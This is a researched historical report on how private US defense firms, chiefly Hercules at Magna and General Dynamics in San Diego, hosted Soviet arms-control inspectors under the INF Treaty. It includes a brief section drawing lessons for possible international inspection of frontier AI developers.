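# Private companies hosting foreign arms control inspectors, and what the practice offers for AI developers

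## How a treaty between states reaches a private company

An on-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international officials to check whether a state is keeping a treaty. Arms control inspectors often want to see factories, which in the United States often belong to private companies. These companies build missiles and rocket motors, and make chemicals, drugs and nuclear components that can also be used in weapons. Since 1988, a number of them have had foreign inspectors at their gates or inside their plants, under treaties the companies did not sign.

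The INF Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in Washington on December 8, 1987, brought Soviet inspectors to American missile companies. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers (U.S. State Department, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, 1987). They had destroyed 2,692 of them by mid-1991. Each side could also inspect the other's missile bases and support sites for 13 years, with 20 short-notice visits a year at first and ten a year by the end.

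### Three parties at the gate

An inspection of a company involves an inspecting state (or, under some treaties, an international body), the company and the host state, where the inspection takes place. The treaty gives the inspecting state a right to inspect and requires the host state to allow it. The company owes the foreign government nothing, but it controls access to the site, holds the secrets there and usually owns the land. If its guards turn the inspectors away, the host state breaks the treaty, even if its own officials were willing to admit them. In the Los Angeles Times article *Arms-Pact Verification Poses Dilemma for U.S.* (1987), published when Washington was still proposing visits to any suspect site, an American official likewise said that a refusal would itself count as a violation.

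Article XI of the INF Treaty named two plants for permanent monitoring, the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant in Russia and Hercules Plant Number 1 at Magna, Utah. It made "the Party whose facility is to be inspected" responsible for making room for the monitors, as though each plant belonged to the state. That wording suited the Soviet Union, where the state owned the missile industry. But Hercules was a private company, and the treaty left the US government to work out how to secure its cooperation.

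Foreign governments that hosted the missiles posed a similar problem, and they got more attention. *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, a historical study, points out that only the two superpowers had legal responsibilities under the treaty. But many of the missiles stood in third countries, and inspections there required those countries' consent. The superpowers therefore reached separate understandings with them, and the treaty's inspection protocol refers to these understandings. The treaty's seventeen articles contain no equivalent for companies.

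### Four routes to access

A host government can deliver a company's plant to inspectors in four ways.

- Ownership: the government owns the site, as with Air Force Plant 19 in San Diego, a launcher factory that the INF negotiators put on their list of American facilities.
- Contract: the government is the customer, and a defense ministry that buys a missile can make the admission of inspectors a term of the purchase.
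- Consent: the company agrees when asked, as an American chemical manufacturer may do when inspectors come under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical arms.
- Statute: the legislature gives officials a power to enter, so that if the chemical manufacturer refuses, the government can ask a court for a warrant.

These routes can overlap at a single plant. The INF Treaty's data list, which the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, keeps online, includes Army depots, an Air Force plant, and sites under the names of Hercules, Martin Marietta, McDonnell-Douglas and General Dynamics, without giving their owners. Listed sites were not always inspected, because Article XI excluded missile production facilities from ordinary inspections. The American exception was the Hercules plant, which inspectors monitored permanently.

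Each route has a weak point. A government that owns the land controls access to the site, but the firm that works there may still have trade secrets inside. A contract reaches companies only while they want the government's money. Consent is quick and easy to arrange, but a company may refuse it when it has something to hide. A statute can reach every company in the country, but in the United States it has to respect the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches.

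In the law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress let companies refuse inspections but let the government seek a warrant if they do. Under the U.S. Code, the owner or operator of a plant may withhold consent "for any reason or no reason". Under a neighboring section, even a facility agreement, in which a host state and an inspecting body fix how inspectors will treat one particular site, may not limit that right. If a company refuses a routine inspection, the government applies for an administrative warrant, a court order that rests on reasonable standards for selecting sites and requires no suspicion of a crime. Officials must give the judge the international inspectors' basis for choosing that plant, according to the text on govinfo, the federal publishing service. If a company refuses a challenge inspection, which one state requests on an allegation that another is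 breaking the treaty, the govinfo text sets a higher bar by requiring a criminal search warrant based on probable cause.

### Escorts and managed access

Host-state officials called escorts stay with inspectors throughout a plant visit and keep them within their treaty rights. Under the INF inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists also hosts, the escorts controlled the inspectors' movements and passed on their requests for clarification. The escorts at the site had to include representatives of the inspected facility, which was a company's only formal role in the procedure.

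In January 1988, the United States created the On-Site Inspection Agency within the Department of Defense to send American inspectors abroad and escort Soviet inspectors in the United States. Counterintelligence was important enough that the director of the FBI chose one of the agency's three deputy directors, according to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website. In *The INF Treaty*, the agency's first director, Army general Roland Lajoie, described the leader of each escort team as the American government's official interpreter of the treaty. A plant manager who thought a Soviet request went too far could therefore raise it with an American officer instead of arguing treaty law with the Soviet inspectors.

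Managed access means letting inspectors check what the treaty covers while shielding other secrets, for example by covering equipment or limiting routes. The INF rules did much of this by setting limits based on size. Inspectors on ordinary visits could look inside any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a missile, a missile stage or another item that the treaty covered. If a container was too small for that, they could only measure it from outside. They could not take their own photographs on these visits. Instead, the escort took pictures at their request with the inspectors' instant cameras, and each side kept a print. Such rules work well for missiles because missiles are big and have, as Lajoie put it, "a very obvious physical signature", so a firm can show that a cabinet holds no missile without opening it.

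### What a company risks and what it may gain

Trade secrets are the most obvious thing at stake, and the INF protocol protected them only in part. Inspectors could not disclose what they learned without permission from the inspecting state, even after they left the job. This stopped an inspector from talking to the press or a rival firm on his own initiative, but he could still report to his own government, which had sent him for that purpose. In the Soviet case, that government also owned the rival factories.

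Many contractors also do classified work for several customers on one site. Lajoie noted that the Hercules complex still produced other kinds of rocket motors while Soviet inspectors watched for Pershing motors, which the treaty banned. A leak there could have damaged a program unrelated to the treaty, and the company could have lost a customer who had never agreed to the visit.

Inspections can also disrupt production. The protocol required inspectors to avoid "unnecessarily hampering or delaying" a plant's operations, which implies that some delay is necessary. An ordinary INF inspection could last 24 hours, or up to 32 if the escort agreed, not counting the briefing beforehand and the report afterwards. Inspections also raise questions of liability, because accidents can happen in a rocket plant even if inspectors follow local safety rules and the host state supplies protective clothing,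 as the protocol required. Inspectors had privileges and immunities, somewhat weaker than a diplomat's by Lajoie's account, so a company that suffered damage might find that its own government was the only practical party to pursue.

The gains are less certain. A company that cooperates keeps the goodwill of a government that may be its largest customer. Inspection can also be a condition of keeping a factory open, which gives a company reason to accept it. The INF Treaty let each side keep building one permitted missile type with a stage that resembled a banned one, with monitors at the factory to confirm that only the permitted missile came out. Some companies earn money by supplying inspectors. Hughes Technical Services, for example, won the contract to supply most of the American monitoring team at Votkinsk.

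### Why Moscow refused, and what its consent meant for American firms

For most of the Cold War none of this affected American companies, because the Soviet Union would not accept on-site inspection. Yet Moscow had proposed international control commissions in 1928, as Kokeyev and Androsov recall in *Verification* (1990), a study they wrote while serving in the Soviet foreign ministry. States would have helped them examine both public and private activity, and the draft barred owners and large shareholders of arms factories from sitting on the commissions. In those years Washington objected, and the State Department told its delegates that the United States would not tolerate inspection by foreign bodies.

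After 1945 the two sides swapped positions. The United States wanted controls in place before it disarmed, while the Soviet Union wanted disarmament first. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, summarizes Moscow's view as being that verification without disarmament was tantamount to espionage. When President Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that each country let the other photograph it from the air, Soviet leaders answered that the pictures would help American bombers find their targets. Kokeyev and Androsov defend this caution for the years when the United States had far more nuclear weapons, but call it an anachronism after the two arsenals reached parity at the turn of the 1970s.

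The change came after Gorbachev took power in March 1985. Kokeyev and Androsov credit the new leadership, which they served, and historians have since given the Soviet military some of the credit. *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, by Savranskaya and Blanton, traces the shift to General Staff studies of the late 1960s and 1970s, in which planners found that an army could not advance across a nuclear battlefield. Gorbachev also believed that the arms race was ruining the Soviet economy. In January 1986 he announced a plan to abolish nuclear weapons, which the General Staff had drafted and which included on-site inspection. According to the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified records, the Americans were surprised when the Soviets accepted their March 1987 demand for inspection at "any time and place".

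Inspection rights were to be reciprocal, so the American demand would also open American factories to Soviet inspectors. "When it comes home to roost, it is a different matter," Secretary of State George Shultz remarked that March. Officials privately told the Los Angeles Times that the American proposal would place 200 Soviets at between six and 14 American sites. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* described a larger plan, with six teams of 100 inspectors and challenge visits at two hours' notice, and reported that the idea had split the intelligence agencies. A Pentagon official told Time that the thought of Soviet inspectors in a Martin-Marietta missile plant "drove our people up the wall".

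In the late summer of 1987, Washington reduced its demand for challenge inspections to only a few facilities. The White House argued that stricter checks had become unnecessary because both sides had agreed to scrap every missile in the class and no factories would be left to inspect. Conservatives such as Senator Orrin Hatch were not persuaded. The treaty that followed allowed much less than the slogan of inspections at any time and place. Lajoie could send his teams only to sites on the agreed list, to look for the missiles that the treaty covered.

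Permanent inspectors came back into the negotiations because of one Soviet factory. Former inspector Scott Ritter (2019) writes in *A Nuclear Weapons Treaty Died Today* that the Soviets disclosed in November 1987 that the SS-25, a missile they meant to keep, had a second stage almost identical to that of the banned SS-20. Lajoie put the difference at less than six inches. Both missiles came from Votkinsk, so the Americans wanted portal monitoring there, in which resident inspectors continuously watch a plant's exits and perimeter to check what leaves. Under reciprocity, the Soviets would get to monitor an American plant in return. American officials expected to offer one of the cruise missile factories in Southern California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Accord Believed Near on Missile Plant Inspection*. The United States had no plant that matched Votkinsk, and the negotiators settled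 on a former Pershing production site in Utah. Soviet, and later Russian, inspectors lived near the company's gate there from 1988 to 2001.

### The same gap in artificial intelligence

Companies also build the most advanced AI systems. Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. To train a model, they run enormous amounts of text and other data through specialised chips in data centers, while software adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model gives useful answers. The finished numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Compute is the processing power the chips supply to train and run models.

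Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit how large a model anyone may train. The agreement would bind the two governments, but in the United States private companies would still hold the weights and training records, and they or their landlords would control entry to the data centers. Researchers have been proposing ways to inspect AI developers since 2023, and any such plan involving foreign inspectors in the United States needs at least one of the four routes: ownership, contract, consent or statute.

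The objects being inspected also differ. Chips in large numbers need big buildings and a lot of electricity, so an inspector could count them much as Soviet teams counted launchers. Model weights are harder to monitor, because a copy can leave through a network cable or on storage drives that one person can carry, whereas a missile stage leaves a plant by road or rail, where a guard with a tape measure can stop it. An inspector allowed to examine the weights closely enough to copy them could also take the company's main product.

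## Soviet inspectors at the Hercules plant in Magna, Utah, 1988 to 2001

Soviet inspectors came to Magna because the United States wanted inspectors at Votkinsk, to make sure that no banned SS-20s left the factory among the permitted SS-25s. Each SS-25 left in a sealed canister, on a railcar much like those that had carried the SS-20. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 meters long and the SS-25's was 3.07 meters, a slightly larger difference than the one Lajoie described. In return, the Soviets got to monitor Hercules Plant Number 1, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II missile from 1982 until June 1987, half a year before the INF Treaty was signed.

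Maynard Glitman, who led the American delegation in Geneva, recalls in a diplomat's oral history, ADST's *The INF Treaty Part III Crossing the Finish Line* (2016), that one American proposal for reciprocal inspections would have let the Soviets demand entry to a Kellogg's cereal factory in case someone was building missiles there. Colonel Bob Linhard of the National Security Council called this a "Fruit Loops problem". Glitman says the Americans then began to talk seriously about which plants they would open in order to get into Soviet ones.

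The CIA made a similar calculation in its February 1988 testimony, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*. It said that only inspections anywhere, at any time and without a right of refusal could offer any hope of guaranteeing that the Soviets had hidden no missiles. But the agency did not think it was in American interests to give Soviet inspectors the same right in the United States. Letting them watch the gates of one former Pershing plant was a much smaller concession.

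### Who selected Magna

Accounts differ on who picked the Hercules plant, even within a single history of the inspections. The chapter that gives the lengths of the missile stages states that the United States designated it "for reasons of reciprocity". The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a later passage in the same history, states that the Soviet Union chose it.

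The treaty text (Reagan Library, 1987) does not fully support either version. Article XI contained two rules for portal monitoring. Under the first, each side could monitor any factory where the other assembled a ground-launched ballistic missile with a stage that looked like a banned one from the outside. Votkinsk met that description, so strictly speaking nobody had to select it, although *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, in The Moscow Times, says the Americans did. Under the second, if a country had no such factory, the other side could monitor "an agreed former missile production facility" where that country had made banned ballistic missiles. This rule applied to the United States, and the article named Hercules Plant Number 1 as the facility.

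Both governments therefore had to agree on Magna, and the text does not show who proposed it. The rule covered only ballistic missiles, so the cruise missile factories in Southern California, which American officials had once expected to offer, did not qualify. Plants that had made Pershings qualified, and Magna was not the only one. Martin Marietta built Pershing II missiles in Orlando, Florida, according to a column in the Altus Times (1987).

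Article XI also tied the length of the Soviet stay to production at Votkinsk. The monitoring could last 13 years, but if, after the second year, neither country assembled one of the lookalike missiles for 12 consecutive months, both would lose the right to monitor until assembly resumed. If the Soviet Union had stopped making the SS-25 in the early 1990s, a decision Hercules had no influence over, the company could have been free of its inspectors about a year later.

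### Preparing the plant

Plant Number 1 was part of the Hercules Bacchus Works, a large complex with several rocket motor plants. Magna was a small town, and Hercules employed more than 4,000 people from around the Salt Lake area, according to the Altus Times. The columnist found most residents friendly to the treaty, though the local hardware store had put up a sign telling customers to arm themselves with a bazooka, and its owner was handing out Bazooka bubble gum inside.

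The On-Site Inspection Agency created a separate directorate for portal monitoring in February 1988 and had about five months to get ready. It had no earlier arrangement to copy, because neither country had ever put its arms factories under round-the-clock foreign inspection. On February 17 and 18, the first Soviet planning delegation came to Utah to discuss site preparations and access to medical care. Its leader was Vladimir Sadovnikov, the general director of the Votkinsk works, which was a Soviet counterpart to Hercules and was about to receive American inspectors.

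In March, April and May, the two governments held week-long technical talks in Washington, Moscow and Vienna on inspection procedures, equipment and housing. Colonel George Connell, one of the officers in charge of portal monitoring, took another Soviet delegation to Magna in April. They then went to Albuquerque to see a full-size model of the scanning equipment that the Americans planned to use at Votkinsk. The Soviets also received diagrams of the site's roads and photographs of the kinds of vehicles that would leave the plant.

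At Magna, Navy Lieutenant Commander James Szatkowski ran the agency's detachment with a small staff of technical managers, contract specialists and security people. They worked with Hercules managers on plant security, and all employees and senior managers had training on the treaty and on security precautions. Szatkowski and the company also began building a double chain-link fence, nine feet high and two miles long, around the 185 acres where Hercules had made Pershing motors. The United States built a road out of the fenced area, and any vehicle that could hold the first stage of a Pershing II had to leave on it.

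The inspection protocol, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, allowed no more than two other exits and barred aircraft from landing inside the perimeter except in an emergency. The treaty had therefore changed how Hercules could move goods and people in and out of its plant before the first inspector arrived.

A week before the inspectors were due, Lajoie flew in for a final review and complimented Hercules on its "cooperation" after what a history on the Federation of American Scientists website calls a difficult start. The history gives no cause for the difficulty, and it is unclear whether the company had objected to anything in particular. Security is a reasonable guess, since the history describes it as a major concern and Hercules was still making other rocket motors inside the fence. But the trouble could also have been about the construction work or the terms of the contract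 under which Hercules took part.

### How a truck left the plant

Colonel Anatoly Samarin and his team of 22 landed in Salt Lake City on July 2, 1988. They were the largest group among 70 Soviet inspectors stationed at six sites in the western United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). Thirteen Magna schoolchildren met them with a banner and had folded 1,000 paper cranes as a gift, according to Deseret News' *Utah Welcomes Soviet Inspectors* (1988). Samarin put off the first inspection until July 5 out of respect for Independence Day.

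From then on the Soviets watched the plant day and night in 24-hour shifts. They observed every vehicle that left, and they walked along the fence at random times. About 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left in an average week, according to the Federation of American Scientists history. How the inspectors could examine a vehicle depended on whether it was large and heavy enough to carry a Pershing II first stage, which was 3.68 meters long and 1.02 meters in diameter.

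Suppose that a truck left in September 1988 with a heavy crate of machine tools, 4 meters long and 1.2 meters wide and high.

1. The truck could have carried a Pershing stage, so American officials had to declare it to the inspectors before it reached the portal. They also had to state whether it contained a missile or stage of that size, and in this case they would have answered no.
2. The driver took the special road to the Soviet inspection area. The inspectors could measure the truck there with a tape and a fixed measuring rod. If it had turned out to be too small for a Pershing stage, they would have had to let it go.
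3. The truck was big enough, so the inspectors checked whether anything inside could be, or could hide, a Pershing stage. The crate was longer and wider than the limits.
4. The Americans now had to show that the crate did not contain a stage. The simplest way was presumably to open it. Once the inspectors had seen the machine tools, the truck could drive on.

In 1988, a crate 3.5 meters long would have passed unopened because it was under the length limit. On December 21, 1989, the two governments signed a memorandum of agreement that cut the limit to 3.25 meters, after which the Americans would have had to account for a 3.5-meter crate.

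The protocol had other rules for trucks that carried large rocket motors of a permitted type. The Americans had to declare the motor, and the inspectors could measure the outside of its shipping container while an escort watched and certified the measurements. Eight times a year they could also look inside a container, but the motor had to stay in it. A photograph on a Federation of American Scientists page shows Soviet inspectors in anti-static suits examining a Hercules motor that had just left the plant, while an American linguist helps them get a question answered.

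The Soviets also had the right to install a machine that could take images through the wall of a container, as the Americans did at Votkinsk. They reserved that right but chose not to install one at Magna. The United States was assembling no missile that looked like a banned one, so a tape measure was probably enough. This was a significant relief for Hercules, because images of a motor's interior could have exposed the design of a product unrelated to the treaty.

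The inspectors had no right to enter the plant. They could establish that no Pershing II first stage had left Plant Number 1 in a vehicle they checked, but not what Hercules was doing inside. In principle, the company could have made new Pershing motors and stored them behind the fence, and the Soviets would have found out only when someone tried to ship one. The inspectors also did not monitor the other rocket motor plants at the Bacchus Works. Because the size limit came from the missile's longest stage, a shorter stage could have left in a crate that nobody had to open. That last gap was not very serious, since a Pershing cannot fly without its first stage.

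Within three days of the end of each month, the Soviet team leader gave the escorts a written report in English and Russian. It gave the number of declared missile shipments and any measurements the inspectors had taken of the containers. The Americans could add comments, and a representative of each side signed it. This gave inspectors a regular way to record suspicions, and the Americans could respond before the report went to Moscow.

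At first, the Soviet inspectors had to stand and watch because their equipment had not arrived. In late July 1988, a cargo plane brought four prefabricated modules that formed a monitoring building, and two small booths for the other exits. American officials examined the cargo at the airport before allowing it near the plant. By mid-October, the Soviets were watching the portal from inside their new building. They later added traffic lights, gate switches and closed-circuit television.

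### Escorts and neighbors

American escorts were always at the site and confirmed the inspectors' measurements. The protocol also gave each side 20 days after receiving the list of proposed resident inspectors to reject anyone it found unacceptable.

Even so, many people worried about espionage. In 1988 Senator Hatch of Utah predicted that the Soviets would send trained intelligence agents, according to Deseret News (2001). He was concerned about other defense companies within 50 kilometers (31 miles) of the site. The protocol let inspectors travel that far, for leisure only and with the escort's permission. The fence and the size limits did not protect those companies, which had no part in the treaty but still had Soviet officials living nearby.

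At first the inspectors lived in a Salt Lake City apartment complex. American officials offered them two choices for permanent housing, and they picked a five-acre site in West Jordan, about eight miles from Magna. The United States built apartments there for 30 people, with a clubhouse, a swimming pool and a tennis court. The complex cost $1.6 million, which the treaty required the Soviet side to pay. The inspectors moved in on April 18, 1989.

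The agency's Magna office received many invitations for the inspectors to speak, attend local events and visit private homes. The Soviet team chief decided which to accept, but visits to private homes were not allowed. Escorts drove the inspectors to every event. The inspectors spoke to service clubs and business groups. According to a caption on a Federation of American Scientists page, they also answered questions at the First Unitarian Church about life in the Soviet Union. Sports events were especially popular. The United States later relaxed the travel limit and let inspectors visit any national park in Utah with an escort.

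### How Votkinsk affected Magna

When the inspectors at Magna raised a question, the American government based its answer on two principles, following the treaty and giving them the same treatment that Americans got at Votkinsk, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. Before the Senate voted, Senator Jake Garn of Utah had refused to approve the treaty until he was sure that Americans at Votkinsk would have the same access and freedom as Soviets at Magna.

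Soviet officials at Votkinsk often brought up how their colleagues were faring in Utah. Connell and Colonel Douglas Englund, who took turns commanding the American team at Votkinsk, frequently flew to Magna on their trips home to see for themselves. The Americans moved into their permanent quarters about two weeks before the Soviets moved into theirs. Hercules and the local escorts could not settle arrangements with the inspectors on their own, because a restriction at Magna could lead to a restriction on Americans at Votkinsk.

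The two sides' inspectors were treated equally, but the Americans at Votkinsk lived less comfortably than the Soviets in Magna. Phyllis Sanders, an American nurse, started work at Votkinsk in February 1991. In a letter reprinted in the Federation of American Scientists history, she wrote that thirty people lived on about two and a half acres. They had to ask a full day ahead to go out, and the Soviets often refused.

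Szatkowski and the Soviet team chief settled minor issues at Magna in weekly meetings, according to the Federation of American Scientists account of the first year. Harder questions from both plants went to the Special Verification Commission, which the treaty had created to deal with disputes. The commission's work led to the memorandum of December 1989, which changed the length limit and set detailed rules for the number of exits, the perimeter patrols, the measurement of missile stages and how the host state had to present them.

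The most serious dispute was at Votkinsk, over an American X-ray machine called CargoScan. During the treaty negotiations, Glitman had asked, half-jokingly, whether X-rays could show what was inside the Soviet canisters. A scientist told him that anything powerful enough would "cook everything between Votkinsk and the Urals". The negotiators put the machine in the treaty anyway, although no one had built one yet.

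By February 1990 the Americans considered CargoScan ready to use, but the Soviets did not. Justin Lifflander, an American inspector at Votkinsk, recalls in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that the Soviets worried about what the X-rays would do to the missile's solid fuel and what the images might reveal about its design. Hercules would have had good reason to raise the same objections if the Soviets had brought an imaging machine to Utah.

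On March 1, a railcar left the factory carrying a missile, and the Soviets would not let the Americans scan it. The two sides agreed to keep it in an inspection building while their governments talked. On March 9, the Soviets opened the canister so the Americans could look inside, then took the missile away without a scan. Two more missiles left the same way that day. Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze. Experts from both countries then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes to the operating procedures, and by the end of the month the Americans were scanning missiles.

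While the railcar sat in the building, the Votkinsk factory accrued fines for late delivery to its customer, the Soviet Defense Ministry. Lifflander writes that the Soviets said the fines totaled $27,000 and asked, only half joking, whether the Americans would help pay. An American company could also face fines for late delivery if a shipment were held at its portal.

There is no sign that the Soviets retaliated at Magna. The history that reprints Sanders's letter says monitoring at both plants developed as the negotiators had intended, with CargoScan the one major exception. Since the Soviets had no imaging machine at Magna, they could not insist on a matching test. When American inspectors later monitored Votkinsk under START, the next major missile treaty, they had no right to use X-ray imaging, according to *Making the World Safer*, published by the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which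 took over the inspection agency's work.

### The end of monitoring in 2001

By 2001 the inspectors were Russian rather than Soviet, and the former Hercules business they monitored was called Alliant Techsystems. The last rotation of inspectors arrived on May 4. The treaty required all of them to leave by May 31, and most planned to fly home on May 30, after lowering the Russian flag at Magna, signing a final monthly report and attending a ceremony at a peace monument in West Jordan.

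Amy Fielding, a spokeswoman for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, told Deseret News that the 13 years had shown "this type of thing can work". That is a fair judgment of the practical arrangements. Foreign inspectors monitored the gates of a private rocket plant throughout, and for at least part of that time the company was shipping other motors past them. But Magna was an easy test of whether portal monitoring can detect cheating, because production of Pershing motors had ended a year before the inspectors arrived and the United States had little reason to restart it in a plant that the Soviets were watching.

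The harm to the company from delays, extra security or lost secrets is harder to judge, because most of the detailed evidence comes from the government, which had its own reasons to call the monitoring a success. When the Deseret News asked Alliant for its view in 2001, a spokesman declined to comment.

The Soviet monitoring building and its booths went into storage in Wendover, on Utah's border with Nevada. They still contain the original Russian furniture and monitoring equipment, according to *Russian Inspection Station*.

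## General Dynamics, short-notice visits and who paid, 1988 to 2001

In San Diego, Soviet inspectors walked through a working factory, whereas those at Magna never went inside the rocket plant. The defense company General Dynamics had production lines in Plant 19, a complex of 1.6 million square feet near the city's airport. Its Convair Division had built mobile launchers there, each holding four ground-launched cruise missiles, which were small pilotless jets that could carry nuclear warheads. The INF Treaty banned both the launchers and the missiles. Soviet teams had inspected the plant three times by March 1990, when the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets at Convair Plant Are Given Red Carpet Treatment* described how the company received them.

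### Where the inspectors could go

A short-notice inspection is a visit to a declared site that the inspecting side announces only hours ahead. In July and August 1988, each side checked the other's declared missiles and launchers in the treaty's baseline inspections. Either side could return for a closeout inspection once a site had given up its banned work. Short-notice visits let inspectors return at other times to check active bases or closed sites. Each side's yearly quotas added up to 185 visits over 13 years, according to the Federation of American Scientists. If the Soviets had spread theirs evenly over the 31 American sites on the treaty's list, each site would have had about six visits before the inspections ended on May 31, 2001.

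The first Soviet visit to Plant 19 was technically a baseline inspection because it took place on July 3, 1988. The difference meant little to the company. Baseline, closeout and short-notice teams were all limited to ten members and 24 hours, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspection Team Composition and Equipment*.

General Dynamics had a second plant on the treaty's list, at Kearny Mesa in San Diego, where it had made the banned missiles themselves. The treaty exempted former missile factories from short-notice visits, so the Soviets could search the factory that had made the launchers but not Kearny Mesa, where General Dynamics could most easily have made a banned missile. Kearny Mesa was still making sea-launched cruise missiles for the Navy, which the treaty permitted and which had a good deal in common with the banned ones. *INF Treaty* (1988), a fact sheet by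 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported that $114 million worth of parts from the Air Force's banned missiles would go to the Navy's program.

### Four hours to get ready

Moscow first gave the US government 24 hours' notice that a team was coming. When the team landed near San Francisco, American officials knew it would go to one of five bases or plants in the West, but not which one. Once the team leader had named Plant 19, the Americans had nine hours to get the inspectors there, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), the inspection agency's official history. General Dynamics found out four hours before the inspection began. The Defense Department could not have warned the company a day ahead, because it did not yet know which site the team would inspect.

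The telephone call came at 3:30 in the morning on July 3, 1988. George Roos, Convair's vice president for human resources, reached his office shortly after five, and the Soviets landed in San Diego at 6:30. The treaty required an hour's briefing before the search, which could therefore start at about 7:30, four hours after the call. The Soviet team leader spoke no English, and the American officer who met him spoke no Russian. Roos had been taking Russian lessons since he learned that the plant was on the list. The team leader grinned broadly at his few words of Russian, and then a Defense Department translator took over.

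Company employees used the four hours to open a small camp in a Plant 19 parking lot. It had lavatories, a large tent for meals, and half a dozen trailers for sleeping and meetings. A cook came from Kearny Mesa and served as many as four meals a day. About 100 people took part in each inspection, counting the Soviets, American officials and General Dynamics employees.

The inspectors split into two or three groups and went through the plant with tape measures, clipboards and large scales, looking for anything the size and shape of a part from the cruise missile system. They typically worked until 11 p.m. and started again at 4 a.m. Including the briefing and the final report, a visit could last more than 32 hours.

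Few employees were at work during the first visit, which fell on the Independence Day weekend. During the next two, production continued while the inspectors walked around. The complex also housed General Dynamics' Space Systems division and several Defense Department agencies, so the Soviets were walking through a site where many people did work unrelated to the treaty.

If inspectors wanted to see inside a shipping box and the company declined to open it, an escort took two photographs for the inspection report, which the two governments could use when they discussed the dispute later. Nobody could force the box open on the spot, and this protected the company in the short run. But if the box was large enough to hold a banned item, a refusal could have put the United States in breach of the treaty. The Los Angeles Times described the procedure but did not report that anyone had used it.

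### The decision to treat inspectors as guests

The treaty set out what inspectors could look at and when they had to leave, but it gave General Dynamics little guidance on how friendly to be. Roos told the newspaper that the company first thought the visits "could be real bad news if improperly handled". He worried that a single diplomatic incident would leave General Dynamics and everyone else involved "in the soup". His solution was to make each inspection so pleasant that it became "a non-event".

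Roos took a course on the treaty at a defense studies institute in Washington, sent several key employees to a think tank for a crash course on Soviet affairs, and wrote a detailed plan for the visits. Each visitor received toiletries, a San Diego Zoo T-shirt and four stamped postcards. The company served charcoal-broiled swordfish and sometimes borscht, but refused the Soviets' request for vodka. Roos left American newspapers and magazines in the sleeping quarters.

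The government had also rehearsed at Plant 19, where American officers held a mock inspection on May 10, 1988, almost eight weeks before the Soviets came, according to the schedule that Harahan reprints. In such exercises, the mock inspectors spoke Russian, passed their requests only through the escorts and usually searched the whole site twice. The exercises tested the companies that owned missile plants as well as the armed forces. Two colonels had recommended postponing them, but Lajoie, who considered the exercises the key to being ready, overruled the colonels.

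The inspection agency relied on people it did not control, including a company cook in San Diego. Lieutenant Colonel Robert Yablonski, who escorted Soviet teams from the San Francisco field office, told Harahan that the rehearsals had shown how little the agency controlled. It had no resources of its own, he said, but had a charter to "influence all of these other people to do what had to be done".

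Roos believed that the first visit set the tone for later inspections in both countries, because people in the Soviet Union heard that the company had treated the team well. His claim is hard to check, and he was describing his own plan. But the hospitality cost little, and inspectors who have slept and eaten are probably less likely to start a dispute.

### Who paid

For most inspections, the treaty required the host state to pay for looking after the inspectors. *Logistics Support for U.S. Perimeter and Portal Monitoring Sites* (Trembley, 1990), an Air Force officer's thesis, lists meals, lodging, work space, transport and any necessary medical care among the things the host had to provide. The inspecting side paid for its travel to the country and for the fuel and servicing of its aircraft. The exceptions were Magna and Votkinsk, where the inspecting side paid for all logistical support.

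The US government was required to provide beds and meals for the Soviet inspectors at Plant 19. General Dynamics supplied both, and the Defense Department later reimbursed the company. The Los Angeles Times reported the reimbursement but not the amount.

As a rough guess, a visit to Plant 19 probably cost well under a million dollars. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) put the American cost of one short-notice visit to a US base at $10,000 to $35,000 for personnel and $8,000 to $80,000 for travel. That covered ten Americans, whereas a visit to Plant 19 involved up to 90. If 60 of them worked for General Dynamics, two days of their time would have cost $60,000 at the study's rate of $500 a day for private contractors, before food and trailers. The true figure could easily be half or double that.

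Portal monitoring cost much more, as the Congressional Budget Office's estimates for the whole treaty show.

| Cost to the United States, in millions of 1990 dollars | At American sites | At Soviet sites |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline and closeout inspections, in total | 10 to 55 | 15 to 25 |
| Short-notice inspections, per year | 1 to 10 | 1 to 2 |
| Setting up portal monitoring | 105 to 110 | 45 to 50 |
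| Running portal monitoring, per year | 20 to 30 | 10 to 20 |

By these figures, the United States spent about twice as much preparing for Soviet inspectors at Magna as it did setting up its own inspectors at Votkinsk. (The comparison leaves out research and development, which presumably included work on the CargoScan X-ray machine.) The main reason was secrecy. The government reportedly spent about $100 million to make communications around Magna more secure, so that the Soviets could not pick up information unrelated to the treaty. It is unclear whether any of that money went to Hercules.

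The estimates also include soldiers and aircraft that the government would have paid for anyway, so they overstate what the treaty added to the budget. Better numbers may not exist. When Senator Jesse Helms asked in 1988 for the cost of carrying out the treaty, the GAO sent him the answer separately because it was classified. The GAO's *Arms Control* (1991) found the costs hard to identify because agencies did not always record treaty spending separately and left out the salaries of full-time military staff.

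### What the companies signed

No access agreement between the US government and either company appears to be public, nor does any figure for what either company received. Such documents may well have existed, since the inspection agency had contract specialists at Magna and Hercules took part under some kind of contract. The evidence is thinner for General Dynamics. Its reimbursement implies some understanding about which expenses the Defense Department would accept, but that could have been a separate contract, an amendment to a production contract or an informal promise to pay the bills.

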